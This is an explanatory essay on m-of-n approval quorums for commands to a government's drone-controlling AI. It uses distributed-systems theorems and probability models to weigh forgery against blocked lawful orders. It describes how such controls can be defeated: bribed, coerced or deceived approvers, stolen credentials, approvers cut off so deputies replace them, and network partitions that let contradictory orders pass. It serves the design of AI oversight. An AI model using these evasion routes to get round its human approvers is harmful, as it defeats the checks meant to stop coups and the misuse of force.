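# Safety versus liveness when commands to government AI need a quorum

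## What a command quorum is and why its threshold matters

A command quorum is a group of people whose combined approval is enough to make a system carry out an order. Suppose an army runs an AI system that can dispatch drones and unmanned vehicles, and the law names five officials who control its use inside the country: the defence minister, the attorney general, the army's senior commander, a judge and the leader of the opposition. The system carries out a domestic deployment order only when three of the five have approved it. A president who wants to send the machines against peaceful protesters must win over three of these officials. But if gunmen attack the capital, kill two of the officials and cut off a third, the president cannot send the machines to defend it.

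Engineers call this kind of rule an m-of-n threshold. A command is valid once at least m of the n named approvers consent, so the rule in the example is 3-of-5. The most familiar version needs two people. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls it dual authorization or two-person control, and its purpose is to reduce the threat from insiders. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty, since two people who always work together may come to collude. It also tells them to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

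A system can enforce a threshold by counting signatures. Cryptography can enforce it more strongly, with a command key that nobody can use until enough approvers take part. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, hid the key as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis and gave each participant a different point on the curve. For a 3-of-5 rule the curve is a parabola. Any three points determine it and so reveal the key, while two points leave every possible key equally likely. Padlocks can also enforce a threshold, but they are impractical. Shamir cites a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists whose cabinet must open only when at least six are present, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys for each scientist. In later schemes the participants produce a signature together without ever assembling the key. The technique is still under official study, and *NIST First Call for Multi-Party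 Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited public submissions of such designs.

### Safety and liveness

The president with three pliable officials and the president with three missing ones illustrate two different failures, each violating a property that computer science has a name for. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, argued that proving a program correct requires proving two essentially different kinds of statement about it: safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In one of his examples, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out, and a safety property is that the first process never puts a message into a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program given correct input eventually finishes. Lamport borrowed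 both terms from Petri nets, an older way of modelling concurrent systems, where, as he recalled in a later note on the paper, their meanings are similar but formally very different.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such runs. Write σ for a whole run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

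- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ lies outside P whatever β is. The violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it.
- P is a liveness property if every α has some β such that αβ lies in P. However badly things have gone so far, the good outcome is still possible.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification of a command system will generally include both. For a command quorum, safety means that the system never authorizes an illegitimate command or two conflicting ones, and liveness means that it eventually authorizes a legitimate one. A system can easily achieve safety alone by being switched off, or liveness alone by obeying anyone.

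A guarantee of eventual approval is too weak for military use, because an order to intercept a missile is useless if the last approval arrives after the impact. Liveness for such commands has to mean approval before a deadline. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, "approved within five minutes" is strictly a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be undone. But the everyday distinction between acting wrongly and failing to act still holds, and it is the one that matters for choosing a threshold.

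### The counting rule

We can work out how much of each failure a threshold can withstand by counting approvers. To forge a command, a conspirator needs valid approvals from m corrupt approvers. "Corrupt" here includes an official who has been bribed, threatened at gunpoint or deceived by a faked intelligence report, or whose credentials a hacker has stolen, because in each case the machine receives an approval that looks genuine.

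To block a command, an opponent must leave fewer than m of the n approvers willing and able to consent. If b are unwilling or unable, n − b remain, which is fewer than m exactly when b is at least n − m + 1. A group of that size is called a blocking set.

The system therefore tolerates m − 1 colluders and n − m absentees. Add the two and m cancels out:

(m − 1) + (n − m) = n − 1.

| Rule | Corrupt approvers needed to forge | Missing approvers needed to block | Colluders tolerated | Absentees tolerated |
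|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

When a command needs m of five approvers, the quorum can tolerate m − 1 colluders and 5 − m absentees, which always add up to four. Raising m by one protects against one more colluder but allows one fewer absentee. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) gives the same figures for signing keys shared among n participants. The key stays secret with up to m − 1 participants compromised, and signing can at best continue with n − m missing, though some schemes tolerate fewer absences.

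The top and bottom rows are common in ordinary administration. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, has an "any-of" rule, under which one qualified person is enough, and an "all-of" rule, under which everyone holds a veto. A purchase that needs the requester, the manager and the finance office is all-of; an emergency exception that any senior clinician may grant is any-of. The framework defaults to all-of because an agent that silently falls back to any-of will act on incomplete authority. That default is sensible for procurement, but it would let one approver with a dead phone block an urgent military order.

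Shamir described the same two extremes with company cheques. If every executive holds a copy of the signing key, the system is convenient but easy to misuse, and if all must cooperate, it is safe but inconvenient. Requiring three signatures means that a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. He singled out the case n = 2m − 1, such as 3-of-5, where the scheme tolerates as many stolen pieces as lost ones. The key's owners can then recover it after losing two pieces, and a thief who obtains two of the remaining three still learns nothing about it. An even split is natural if the designer has no idea which failure is more likely or worse, but a government usually has some idea.

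A corrupt approver can count against both tolerances, because he can sign improper orders and withhold his signature from proper ones. If c approvers are corrupt and a others are absent, the system stays safe while c is at most m − 1, and stays live while c + a is at most n − m. Under 3-of-5, a lawful order can still get through with one saboteur and one official in hospital, but a second saboteur could block it.

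Only naming more approvers can raise the combined number of absentees and colluders that a quorum tolerates. Going from 3-of-5 to 3-of-7 raises the tolerable absentees from two to four and leaves the tolerable colluders at two. A 4-of-7 rule tolerates three of each. But each added approver is another person someone could bribe, threaten, hack or kill, and each needs vetting, a device and a secure line. The number of groups that could approve a conspirator's command also rises, from ten trios under 3-of-5 to 35 trios under 3-of-7 or 35 groups of four under 4-of-7.

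Brandão and colleagues make this point about machines. Splitting a key gives attackers more targets because each share becomes one, and where the tolerance for compromise is low, attacking the split key can be easier than attacking a single well-guarded key. If compromised participants never return to a healthy state, they accumulate in a long-running system until they reach its threshold, so designers need a way to refresh or replace the shares. Brandão and colleagues wanted to dispel the idea that "a higher threshold directly means higher security". The table shows one reason this idea is wrong, which is that a higher threshold helps against forgery but hurts against everything else.

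Counting approvers also leaves out how they are connected. A single bomb could remove a blocking set if three approvers work in one building, and a single software flaw may compromise three who carry the same model of phone. If one minister appointed three of the five, a conspirator may need to win over only that minister. These are called common-cause failures. The threshold rule still holds when they happen, but it doesn't show that one event can take out all three approvers. Nor does a threshold necessarily prevent contradictory orders. Under 2-of-5, two pairs with no member in common could approve opposite commands, which is why designers of distributed computer systems insist on quorum intersection, an overlap between any two quorums.

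### Why an approval may be missing

A machine waiting for a third approval detects only that the approval has not arrived, not why. The approver may be dead. She may be alive but unable to communicate because an enemy is jamming the network or has cut a cable. She may have lost the card, password or key that proves who she is. Or she may have read the order and decided against it.

The right response differs in each case. A member who dies should be succeeded by someone whose authority was arranged in advance. A broken link requires another channel, or waiting if the deadline allows it. Lost credentials should be replaced by someone the conspirators do not control. All three are faults, and a well-run system tries to work around them quickly.

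Refusal is a harder case because it may be the safeguard working as intended. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals from the research group Forethought, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where various military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought thinks these refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. A reliability measure based on the share of orders carried out would have counted them as failures.

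Liveness therefore counts only legitimate commands. If the order is unlawful and three of the five officials withhold their consent, the system has lost no liveness. Under any m-of-n threshold, it takes n − m + 1 officials to block a command, whether they are obstructing a lawful deployment or conscientiously refusing an unlawful one. Under 5-of-5 that number is one, so a single official can prevent a coup but can also leave a city undefended. No choice of m makes obstruction hard while keeping conscientious refusal easy, because the rule does not distinguish between them.

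People can't always tell whether a command is legitimate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) includes a scenario in which a government, under pressure from a rival power, buys robots to replace soldiers and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which takes priority. With a quorum, officials decide such conflicts by vote instead of leaving them to the machine's training, but they may disagree in good faith about whether a crowd is a protest or an insurrection. Their vote determines what the machine does, though the legitimacy of the order may remain in dispute until a court rules months later, and perhaps after that. So any claim that a quorum "failed" by blocking a command depends on a judgment about whether the command was legitimate, which is often what the parties disagreed about in the first place.

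The causes of a missing approval can also be hard to tell apart, sometimes by design. An official who doesn't want to refuse openly can leave the phone unanswered. A leader who cannot get a third approval can declare the official withholding it unreachable and call on that official's deputy, or have the official's line cut to make the declaration true. Any procedure for replacing a dead or isolated approver can therefore also be used to bypass one who has refused. Letting approvers record a signed refusal helps somewhat, since a recorded refusal is hard to pass off as a dead line, but it doesn't help an approver whom the leader cuts off before she can answer.

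### Why the question arises for government AI, and what evidence bears on it

Military orders have always needed many people to carry them out, any of whom could refuse. Forethought argues that advanced AI would remove this need for human cooperation. A quorum would give a few people the power to refuse when a command is issued, and Forethought lists multi-party authorization among the rules that could make autonomous weapons harder to turn on domestic opponents. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, already includes a step where such a rule would go. It requires any AI recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems to pass a human-approval gate before it takes effect.

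How many people should have to approve a command is partly a mathematical question and partly a historical one. Theorems about distributed computers show what no arrangement of approvers can achieve under stated assumptions about faults and networks. Probability models estimate how likely a given threshold is to fail, but these estimates are only as good as the guesses behind them, especially the guess that approvers fail independently.

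The remaining evidence is by analogy, and some of the analogies are close. Nuclear forces have faced this trade-off for decades, but much of the record is secret, and no state has ever had to launch in retaliation, so the liveness of those systems has never been tested under those conditions. Shared-key systems in daily use provide records of actual thefts and lost credentials, though a thief seeking money may behave differently from a general seeking power. Timings of human decisions and measurements of damaged or jammed networks help answer the narrower question of whether three approvals can arrive before a given deadline. The best record of deliberate refusal comes from legislatures and boards whose members stayed away to deny a quorum, or whose seats nobody filled.

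## What distributed-systems theorems prove about quorums

The five officials who control the army's drones have to guard against forgery, where a conspirator collects enough approvals for an illegitimate order, and contradiction, where two orders that cannot both be carried out each collect enough approvals. Computer scientists have studied both problems, because a bank that keeps its records on several computers needs the copies to agree even when some computers crash or fall under a hacker's control. Their theorems show that preventing contradiction takes more approvers than preventing forgery.

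Suppose f of the n approvers are Byzantine, meaning they may behave in any way, including lying and approving contradictory commands. The number of approvals required, m, must exceed f so that the corrupt approvers cannot forge a command on their own. It must also be at most n − f, because they may withhold consent from lawful orders. Some value of m meets both conditions whenever n is at least 2f + 1. For example, a 3-of-5 rule meets both with two corrupt approvers.

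A single machine that receives every approval can prevent contradictory orders by keeping a list of valid orders and rejecting any new one that conflicts with them. But an army has many machines at many bases, and each base acts on the approvals that reach it. During a network partition, a break that splits the approvers into groups that can't reach one another, one base may hold a valid order to guard a bridge while another holds one to blow it up.

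### Why two quorums must share an honest approver

Suppose any two of four approvers, A, B, C and D, can issue an order. A cut cable then separates A and B from C and D. A and B order the drones to guard the bridge. C and D have heard that the enemy captured it, so they order the drones to destroy it. The two orders conflict, but both are valid, and every approver acted honestly.

The remedy is to make quorums so large that any two of them share at least one honest approver, who will not approve both orders. We can work out the required size in four steps:

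1. Two quorums of m approvers contain 2m names between them. Only n approvers exist, so at least 2m − n of them belong to both quorums.
2. Up to f of these shared approvers may be Byzantine and approve both orders. At least one is certain to be honest only if 2m − n > f.
3. The Byzantine approvers may instead refuse to approve anything, so the honest ones must be able to form a quorum alone. That requires m ≤ n − f.
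4. Putting the largest permitted m into step 2 gives 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f. Since these are whole numbers, n ≥ 3f + 1.

With one Byzantine approver, the smallest system that works has four members and a threshold of three. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at most one of whom is corrupt. Two conflicting orders could therefore both pass only if an honest member approved both, which honest members do not do. If the corrupt member refuses to take part, the other three can still meet the threshold.

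The 3-of-5 rule fails this test because two groups of three drawn from five people may share only one member. A corrupt attorney general could approve a deployment with the defence minister and the army's commander, then approve a stand-down with the judge and the leader of the opposition. One corrupt official is therefore enough to produce contradictory orders under this rule, although forging an order takes three. A 4-of-5 rule would stop her even if she had an accomplice, but no order could be approved if two officials were missing.

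Large quorums prevent contradictory decisions, but they don't ensure that the approvers reach one. If two of four approvers want to guard the bridge and two want to destroy it, neither order gets the three votes it needs. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) describes how PBFT, a standard protocol, gets past such a split. A leader proposes an order and the members vote on it. Each member who sees m votes for the order "locks" on it and votes a second time, and the order takes effect after m second votes. If the leader is dead or dishonest, another takes over. A member may drop a lock only after m members report that they are not locked on that order. Once an order has taken effect, m members are locked on it, so any group of m members includes at least one honest member who will report being locked.

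No cleverer procedure can manage with fewer approvers unless the network is more dependable. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, proved this in 1988 for networks where messages may be late or lost for a while but arrive within a fixed time from some unknown moment on. Their argument works with three officials, P, Q and R, of whom one may be faulty:

- If R is dead and P and Q both favour deployment, they must be able to order it without R.
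- If P is dead and Q and R both favour a stand-down, they must be able to order it without P.
- Now suppose that all three are alive, Q is corrupt, and jamming delays every message between P and R. Q behaves towards P as a supporter of deployment and towards R as a supporter of the stand-down. P sees exactly what she would see if R were dead, and settles on deployment. R settles on the stand-down.

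Unforgeable signatures do not help, because both of Q's signatures are genuine. Replacing each official with a group of up to f people extends the proof to any n up to 3f. Dwork and colleagues also compared the number of participants that agreement requires under other assumptions:

| Type of fault | Messages always arrive within a known time | Messages arrive on time only after an unknown moment | Messages may take arbitrarily long |
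|---|---|---|---|
| Participant stops | Any number of faults tolerable | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Any number of faults tolerable | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

These figures are for participants who only need to agree among themselves. A drone base is outside the group and has to learn the result from it, so a corrupt majority could send it a false one. *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) gives the usual limits for Byzantine protocols with n participants as fewer than n/2 faults when message timing is dependable and fewer than n/3 when it is not. So to withstand two corrupt approvers, a government needs five approvers in total on a dependable network or seven on an undependable one.

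Special hardware can also reduce the number of members needed. *DuoBFT* (Arun and Ravindran, 2020) describes protocols in which a protected chip numbers every message and never signs two messages with the same number. A corrupt member can still stay silent but can't tell different colleagues different things, so 2f + 1 members are enough. Researchers have found security holes in chips of this kind, and a shared flaw would be a common-cause failure. *DuoBFT* therefore lets each user choose between a quick answer that relies on the chips and a slower one that holds even if an attacker has broken them.

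### What one more required approval buys

The four steps assumed the same number of faults for safety and for liveness, but a designer can set the two separately. Let the system stay safe with up to S faulty approvers and live with up to L. The conditions become 2m − n > S and m ≤ n − L, and together they give 2L + S < n. As fractions of the membership this is

2t_L + t_S ≤ 1,

where t_L is the tolerance for liveness and t_S the tolerance for safety. Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, call this a classic impossibility result, and it holds for every protocol under partial synchrony, the timing model that Dwork and colleagues used. Their three-group argument shows why. Put L members in each of P and R, since the system must be able to act without either group, and S members in the lying group Q. If n is no larger than 2L + S,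 the lie succeeds.

Simple authorization has a gentler limit. Its tolerances for colluders and absentees add up to n − 1, or about 1 as fractions, so each absentee counts once instead of twice. With seven approvers the figures are:

| Rule | Missing approvers tolerated | Corrupt approvers tolerated before forgery | Corrupt approvers tolerated before contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
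| 5-of-7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6-of-7 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 7-of-7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Requiring one more approval means the system can tolerate one fewer absent approver. In return, it can withstand one more forger, or two more approvers who would sign contradictory orders. A higher threshold is therefore more worthwhile when contradictory orders are the main worry. A bare majority protects tolerably well against forgery, but it gives no protection against even one approver who signs contradictory orders.

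### Different thresholds for different decisions

If every command needs the same number of votes, a routine patrol and a lethal strike must have the same balance of safety and liveness. Malkhi and colleagues showed how to avoid this in a digital ledger. The members vote under one internal rule, and each user decides how many votes to wait for before treating a payment as final. Someone receiving a million dollars can wait for more votes than someone receiving five dollars, since more members might join a fraud for the larger sum. A user who sees votes for conflicting payments can also start waiting for more votes.

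In that design, the internal rule still limited how much safety a cautious user could get. Among seven members with an internal quorum of five, a user who waited for all seven votes was protected against four corrupt members, not six. Corrupt members could push a rival record through the smaller internal quorum, and honest members following the rules would then vote for it too. Neu and colleagues fixed this by adding a round of voting and a permanent lock, so that an honest member never votes against a record it has accepted. Each user can then choose any point on the limit where safety is at least as well protected as liveness. If one user waits for five votes and another for seven, their records can conflict only if at least five members are corrupt.

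Neu and colleagues tested the idea on the history of Ethereum, a blockchain whose voting computers are called validators. On 12 May 2023, a software bug took many validators offline at about 17:20. A user waiting for 67% of the votes would have seen confirmations resume at about 18:30, and a user waiting for 99% at about 20:50. Over the four and a half months they studied, 95% of confirmations for the user waiting for 99% arrived within 30 minutes, which was 60% longer than under Ethereum's standard rule. In return, that user was safe even if 98% of validators were corrupt, compared with 33% under the standard rule.

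A government could likewise require five of seven approvals for a patrol and all seven for a strike. But ledger users choose a threshold to protect their own money. A commander who could choose the threshold for his own orders would have a strong incentive to pick the lowest. The law would therefore have to set the threshold for each type of order, and officials would then argue about how to classify orders, for example whether an armed patrol counts as a strike.

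Malkhi and colleagues also get higher fault tolerance by assuming that some corrupt members are "alive-but-corrupt", meaning that they will break safety if they can but will otherwise keep the system running. With an internal quorum of 70% and a user who waits for 80%, the ledger can withstand 20% fully Byzantine members plus almost 30% alive-but-corrupt ones. The assumption makes sense for people who earn fees from a working ledger. It might also fit an official who wants to sell favours, but applying it to a foreign agent who wants to stop the country defending itself would be reckless.

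### Two impossibility results

Two theorems show that a distributed system cannot guarantee both safety and liveness under certain conditions, though designers often cite them as proof that no system can ever be both safe and live. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) proves that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may stop without warning. The result holds even if every message arrives intact and no participant lies. But it assumes that participants have no synchronized clocks and can't use time-outs, so they can't tell a stopped participant from a slow one.

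The proof starts with a group that must agree on yes or no. A sequence of possible starting positions runs from unanimous no to unanimous yes, changing one member's opinion at a time. If each position led to a fixed outcome, the outcome would switch somewhere between two neighboring positions, which differ in only one member's opinion. But if that member falls silent, the others must still decide, and they will decide the same way in both cases because they can't see the difference. So at least one of the two positions can lead to either outcome. Fischer and colleagues then showed that an adversary can keep the group undecided forever by delaying the right messages, even if no member fails and every message eventually arrives.

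This result doesn't apply to a plain 3-of-5 count, because the count never has to settle on "no". The order takes effect once three approvals arrive, and otherwise nothing happens. The theorem does apply when approvers must choose between guarding the bridge and destroying it, or when a deputy may act only after the group has agreed that an official is dead. To make agreement achievable in practice, Fischer and colleagues recommended more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring only that a decision be reached with probability 1. They also gave a procedure that always works if a majority is alive at the start and nobody dies while it runs. It can therefore tolerate the deaths of a minority of officials before deliberation begins, but it isn't guaranteed to work if an official dies during deliberation.

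The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000, concerns lost messages rather than dead participants. The name stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Gilbert and Lynch state in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that if communication can fail, no service can keep a shared record that behaves like a single copy and also guarantee an answer to every request. Suppose a drone base asks the nearest command server whether an order still stands, and any cancellation would have gone to another server that the nearest one can't reach. The nearest server has the same information whether or not someone has cancelled the order, so it can either answer and risk being wrong or wait.

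A partition need not stop everything, because the theorem's definition of availability requires an answer from every working server, including those cut off with a small minority. Under a 5-of-7 rule, a partition that leaves five approvers connected lets those five carry on safely, while a split of four and three stops both sides. How often military links fail in this way has to be measured. Gilbert and Lynch point out that neither theorem directly implies the other. They also note that a large system can make different choices in different parts. An army could let bases share maps that may be out of date, but refuse to act on a strike order until it has confirmed that the order is current.

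### What a deadline changes

Under most of these results, a late decision still counts as a success. Dwork and colleagues prove that a decision will come within a calculable time after the network recovers, but no participant knows when it will recover. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure a decision in time when a missile is ten minutes from a city.

One reason to favour safety over liveness in a ledger, according to Neu and colleagues, is that an outage can be repaired relatively easily by removing faulty members from outside the protocol, whereas a contradiction has already done its harm. This reasoning assumes there is time for the repair, and after a missed deadline there is none. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) observed that a requirement to respond within a fixed time has many of the characteristics of safety. In air defence, then, failing to act in time is as irreversible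 as acting wrongly, so this reason for preferring safety no longer applies, though it still does for orders that can wait a week.

A designer might respond by setting a maximum delay and treating anyone slower as faulty. Dwork and colleagues warn that if the limit is too short, all the participants could soon count as faulty, and the guarantees don't cover what faulty participants decide. An attacker could cause this deliberately by jamming communications. If the rules also replaced late approvers with deputies, the attacker would help choose who approves.

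Malkhi and colleagues offer a more careful way to use a time limit. Once members have seen enough votes for an order, they wait for twice the longest delay that the user believes possible. If enough of them report that no conflicting order appeared in that time, the user can act. With a five-minute deadline, the assumed delay has to be below two and a half minutes. The time limit helps liveness but makes safety depend on the network, because two contradictory orders may both pass if an enemy can hold messages back for longer than the user assumed.

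Reaching agreement also takes time, even on a network that works perfectly. Gilbert and Lynch note that agreement needs f + 1 rounds of messages if up to f participants may crash, and f + 2 rounds after a period of disruption. Computers can complete these rounds in a fraction of a second. If an official must read and consider a message in each round, three rounds may use up the whole warning time. A plain count of approvals then has a large advantage because it needs only one round.

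### Where officials differ from computers

The proofs behind flexible consensus assume that an adversary picks the corrupt members before the protocol starts, but officials can change sides during the meeting. A persuasive minister may win over three colleagues in an afternoon with an argument or a false report, and none of them would consider themselves corrupt. Persuasion can also help, since two officials who favour different responses may talk and settle on one without the locks and leader changes that computers need.

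The number f is an assumption too. Nobody can count the officials who would approve a coup, and a government that plans for two has no guarantee if there are three. A probability model can replace the fixed number with an estimate, but the estimate still requires evidence about how officials behave. Neu and colleagues note that in June 2023 one organization, Lido, controlled more than a third of Ethereum's validators, so a single failure there could have exceeded the one-third limit. Approvers who owe their seats to one person create the same risk. Malkhi and colleagues let a user who discovers a wrong assumption adopt a more cautious one and revise which payments count as final, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

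The rule that honest members never approve two contradictory orders is also stricter than it sounds. Neu and colleagues can identify corrupt members after a contradiction because only corrupt members will have voted both ways. But an honest official may approve a deployment at noon and a withdrawal at one o'clock because the facts changed. If orders were numbered and each expressly replaced the last, bases could treat the withdrawal as a change of plan, though a base that has lost contact may never receive the later order.

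These theorems also don't address whether a decision is legitimate. They require participants to agree on a value that one of them proposed or that they all started with. If seven approvers follow every step and authorize firing on a peaceful march, the protocol has worked correctly.

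## Probability models for choosing how many must approve

The quorum theorems assume a fixed number of corrupt approvers, but no government knows that number. A probability model instead uses the chance that an approver will act wrongly. Let c be the chance that any one approver would consent to an illegitimate command, and let u be the chance that any one approver fails, deliberately or not, to consent to a legitimate command in time.

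Suppose, for now, that approvers fail independently of one another. The number of corrupt approvers then follows the binomial distribution, written Bin(n, c), which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Safety fails when at least m approvers are corrupt, and liveness fails when at least n − m + 1 are unavailable:

P(safety fails) = P(Bin(n, c) ≥ m)

P(liveness fails) = P(Bin(n, u) ≥ n − m + 1)

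Raising m lowers the first probability and raises the second. To weigh them against each other, a designer needs the cost ratio κ (the Greek letter kappa), which is the expected cost of occasions for illegitimate commands divided by that of occasions for legitimate ones. It counts both frequency and harm. If plotters try to misuse the army's drones a tenth as often as a real emergency calls for them, and a successful misuse does ten times as much harm as a blocked defence, κ is 1. The best threshold is the m that minimizes

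κ × P(safety fails) + P(liveness fails).

### A worked example with five approvers

Take five approvers with c = 0.05 and u = 0.10, figures chosen only for illustration.

| Rule | Illegitimate command passes | Legitimate command blocked | Best rule when κ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 23% | 0.001% | below 0.002 |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.002 to 0.38 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 0.38 to 65 |
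| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 65 to 11,000 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% | above 11,000 |

At κ = 1, the best rule is 3-of-5. Requiring a fourth approval is worthwhile only when κ exceeds about 65, for example if coup attempts were as common as emergencies and 65 times as harmful as a blocked defence.

The boundaries in the last column come from a short formula. Moving from m to m + 1 changes the outcome only when exactly m approvers consent, so the move pays once κ exceeds

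((1 − u)/c)^m × (u/(1 − c))^(n − m).

For m = 3, the boundary is 18³ × 0.105², or about 65. Each additional required approval multiplies it by (1 − u)(1 − c)/(uc), which is 171 here. A designer who is sure of c and u therefore needs only a rough estimate of κ, since 3-of-5 is best for any κ between 1 and 50.

Suppose an attack kills two of the five approvers. The three survivors can never meet the 4-of-5 rule. The 3-of-5 rule needs all three of them, and each is available with probability 0.9, so it fails 27% of the time. The 2-of-5 rule fails only 2.8% of the time.

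Such attacks may be common among the emergencies that matter, because an enemy has good reason to strike the approvers first. At κ = 1, 2-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 if more than about 6% of legitimate occasions begin with the loss of two approvers. The best threshold therefore depends heavily on whether the rules allow dead approvers to be replaced quickly.

### Group size and the order of approval

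The economics paper *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies the same problem in companies, which must accept or reject good and bad projects that their members judge imperfectly. A committee accepts a project when at least k of its n members approve. A hierarchy passes the project up level by level and accepts it only if every level approves, which amounts to unanimity. In a polyarchy, any one unit can accept it. The paper measures how bad the stream of projects is with a ratio that works like κ. It is the share of bad projects times the loss from each, divided by the share of good projects times the gain from each.

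A worse stream of projects provably calls for a larger required majority. A simple majority is best if κ = 1 and members are equally likely to make either kind of mistake. The required number should also grow with the committee, though by less than the committee does. In the worked example, going from five approvers to seven raises the best threshold at κ = 1 from three to four. Under 4-of-7, illegitimate commands pass 0.02% of the time and legitimate ones fail 0.27% of the time, and both failures are rarer than under 3-of-5.

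A hierarchy saves work because higher levels don't review commands that lower levels reject. With five levels and the chances above, an average of 1.05 officials would review an illegitimate command, while in a committee all five would. But a legitimate command has to pass through the levels one after another. If each official takes three minutes, a chain of five takes fifteen minutes, while a committee whose members all receive the request at once takes three. Sah and Stiglitz note that delay costs are lowest for the committee and highest for the hierarchy.

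A theorem by Moore and Shannon shows how to build dependable circuits from undependable parts, which may suggest that enough approvers would make any system reliable. Sah (1991) points out that the theorem relies on an infinite number of components, which in economic terms means an infinite cost.

Small additions can still help a great deal. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, calculated the reliability of PBFT, the Byzantine voting protocol, when each computer has a 1% chance of being faulty:

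| Computers | Votes required | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 4 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 5 | 99.997% | 99.997% |

Adding a fifth computer to a four-computer system makes a safety failure, in which the system reaches contradictory decisions, up to 60 times less likely, and a liveness failure only 1.67 times more likely. Requiring four votes out of five prevents contradictory decisions even when two computers are corrupt. The usual theory treats four- and five-computer systems as equivalent because both are guaranteed to withstand only one fault. The five-computer system is also safer than the seven-computer one, though more prone to liveness failures.

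Frank and colleagues object to the fixed fault limit f because any number of machines can fail, so every guarantee holds only with some probability. They also calculated that, if machines fail only by stopping, nine with an 8% failure rate, deciding by majority, are as reliable as three with a 1% rate. By that arithmetic, a government could compensate for officials who are often unreachable by naming more of them. But the calculation assumes that faults are independent, and Frank and colleagues call modelling correlated failures an open challenge.

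### Whether better security calls for a higher threshold

People who hold bitcoin, a digital currency, face a private version of the problem, because a lost key can lock them out of their own money. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, treated the choice of threshold as the minimization of expected loss. They write τ for the fraction m/n, p(τ) for the chance that the owner can collect enough signatures, and q(τ) for the chance that a thief can. If the owner cannot, the coins' whole value V is lost to her. If both can, they assume an even chance that the thief gets there first. The expected loss is

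(V/2) × p(τ) × q(τ) + V × (1 − p(τ)).

They assume that p(τ) = 1 − aτ²/2 and q(τ) = 1 − bτ²/2, so a and b measure how fast a higher threshold reduces the owner's access and the thief's. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives abτ² = b − a, and the best threshold is

τ* = √((b − a)/ab).

The best threshold rises when a falls or b rises. Stamping a key on a fireproof metal plate lowers a, because the owner is less likely to lose it. Moving a key from a drawer to a safe raises b. With a = 1, raising b from 1.5 to 2 moves the best threshold from 0.58 to 0.71, or from about 4-of-7 to 5-of-7.

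Ray and Saraswathi reason that the threshold should rise as theft becomes less likely, because less theft reduces the downside of a high threshold for the owner. The binomial model usually gives the opposite answer. If better vetting reduces c from 5% to 1%, the best rule for five approvers at κ = 1 drops from three approvals to two, because the third approval would prevent fewer forgeries.

The difference comes from how strong the attacker is. In Ray and Saraswathi's model with b = 2, a thief has a 75% chance of obtaining half the signatures. A modest threshold does little to stop such a thief, and better security makes additional signatures worth requiring. In the binomial model, better security can also justify a higher threshold, but only if c is greater than m/n, which means a plotter could expect to control more than m approvers. In both models, better availability favors a higher threshold.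 If u falls from 10% to 1%, the best rule in the worked example rises from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5.

Ray and Saraswathi also let the threshold change over time. In one of their examples, a company requires two of three executives to sign, then any one of them after a year, then only the chairman after five years. If both the owner and the thief gradually lose access, the threshold should fall. If only the owner loses access, it should stay the same, because in their formula the theft loss and the benefit of retaining access shrink together.

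The paper states that if the thief gains access over time, the threshold should still fall as long as the owner loses access faster than the thief gains it, and should rise otherwise. But its formula for each stage gives a rising threshold whenever the thief is gaining access at all, because the thief's average access is greater in every later stage. For a command quorum, this means a threshold that falls over time suits a system in which stolen credentials expire, and is dangerous where an enemy can keep recruiting officials.

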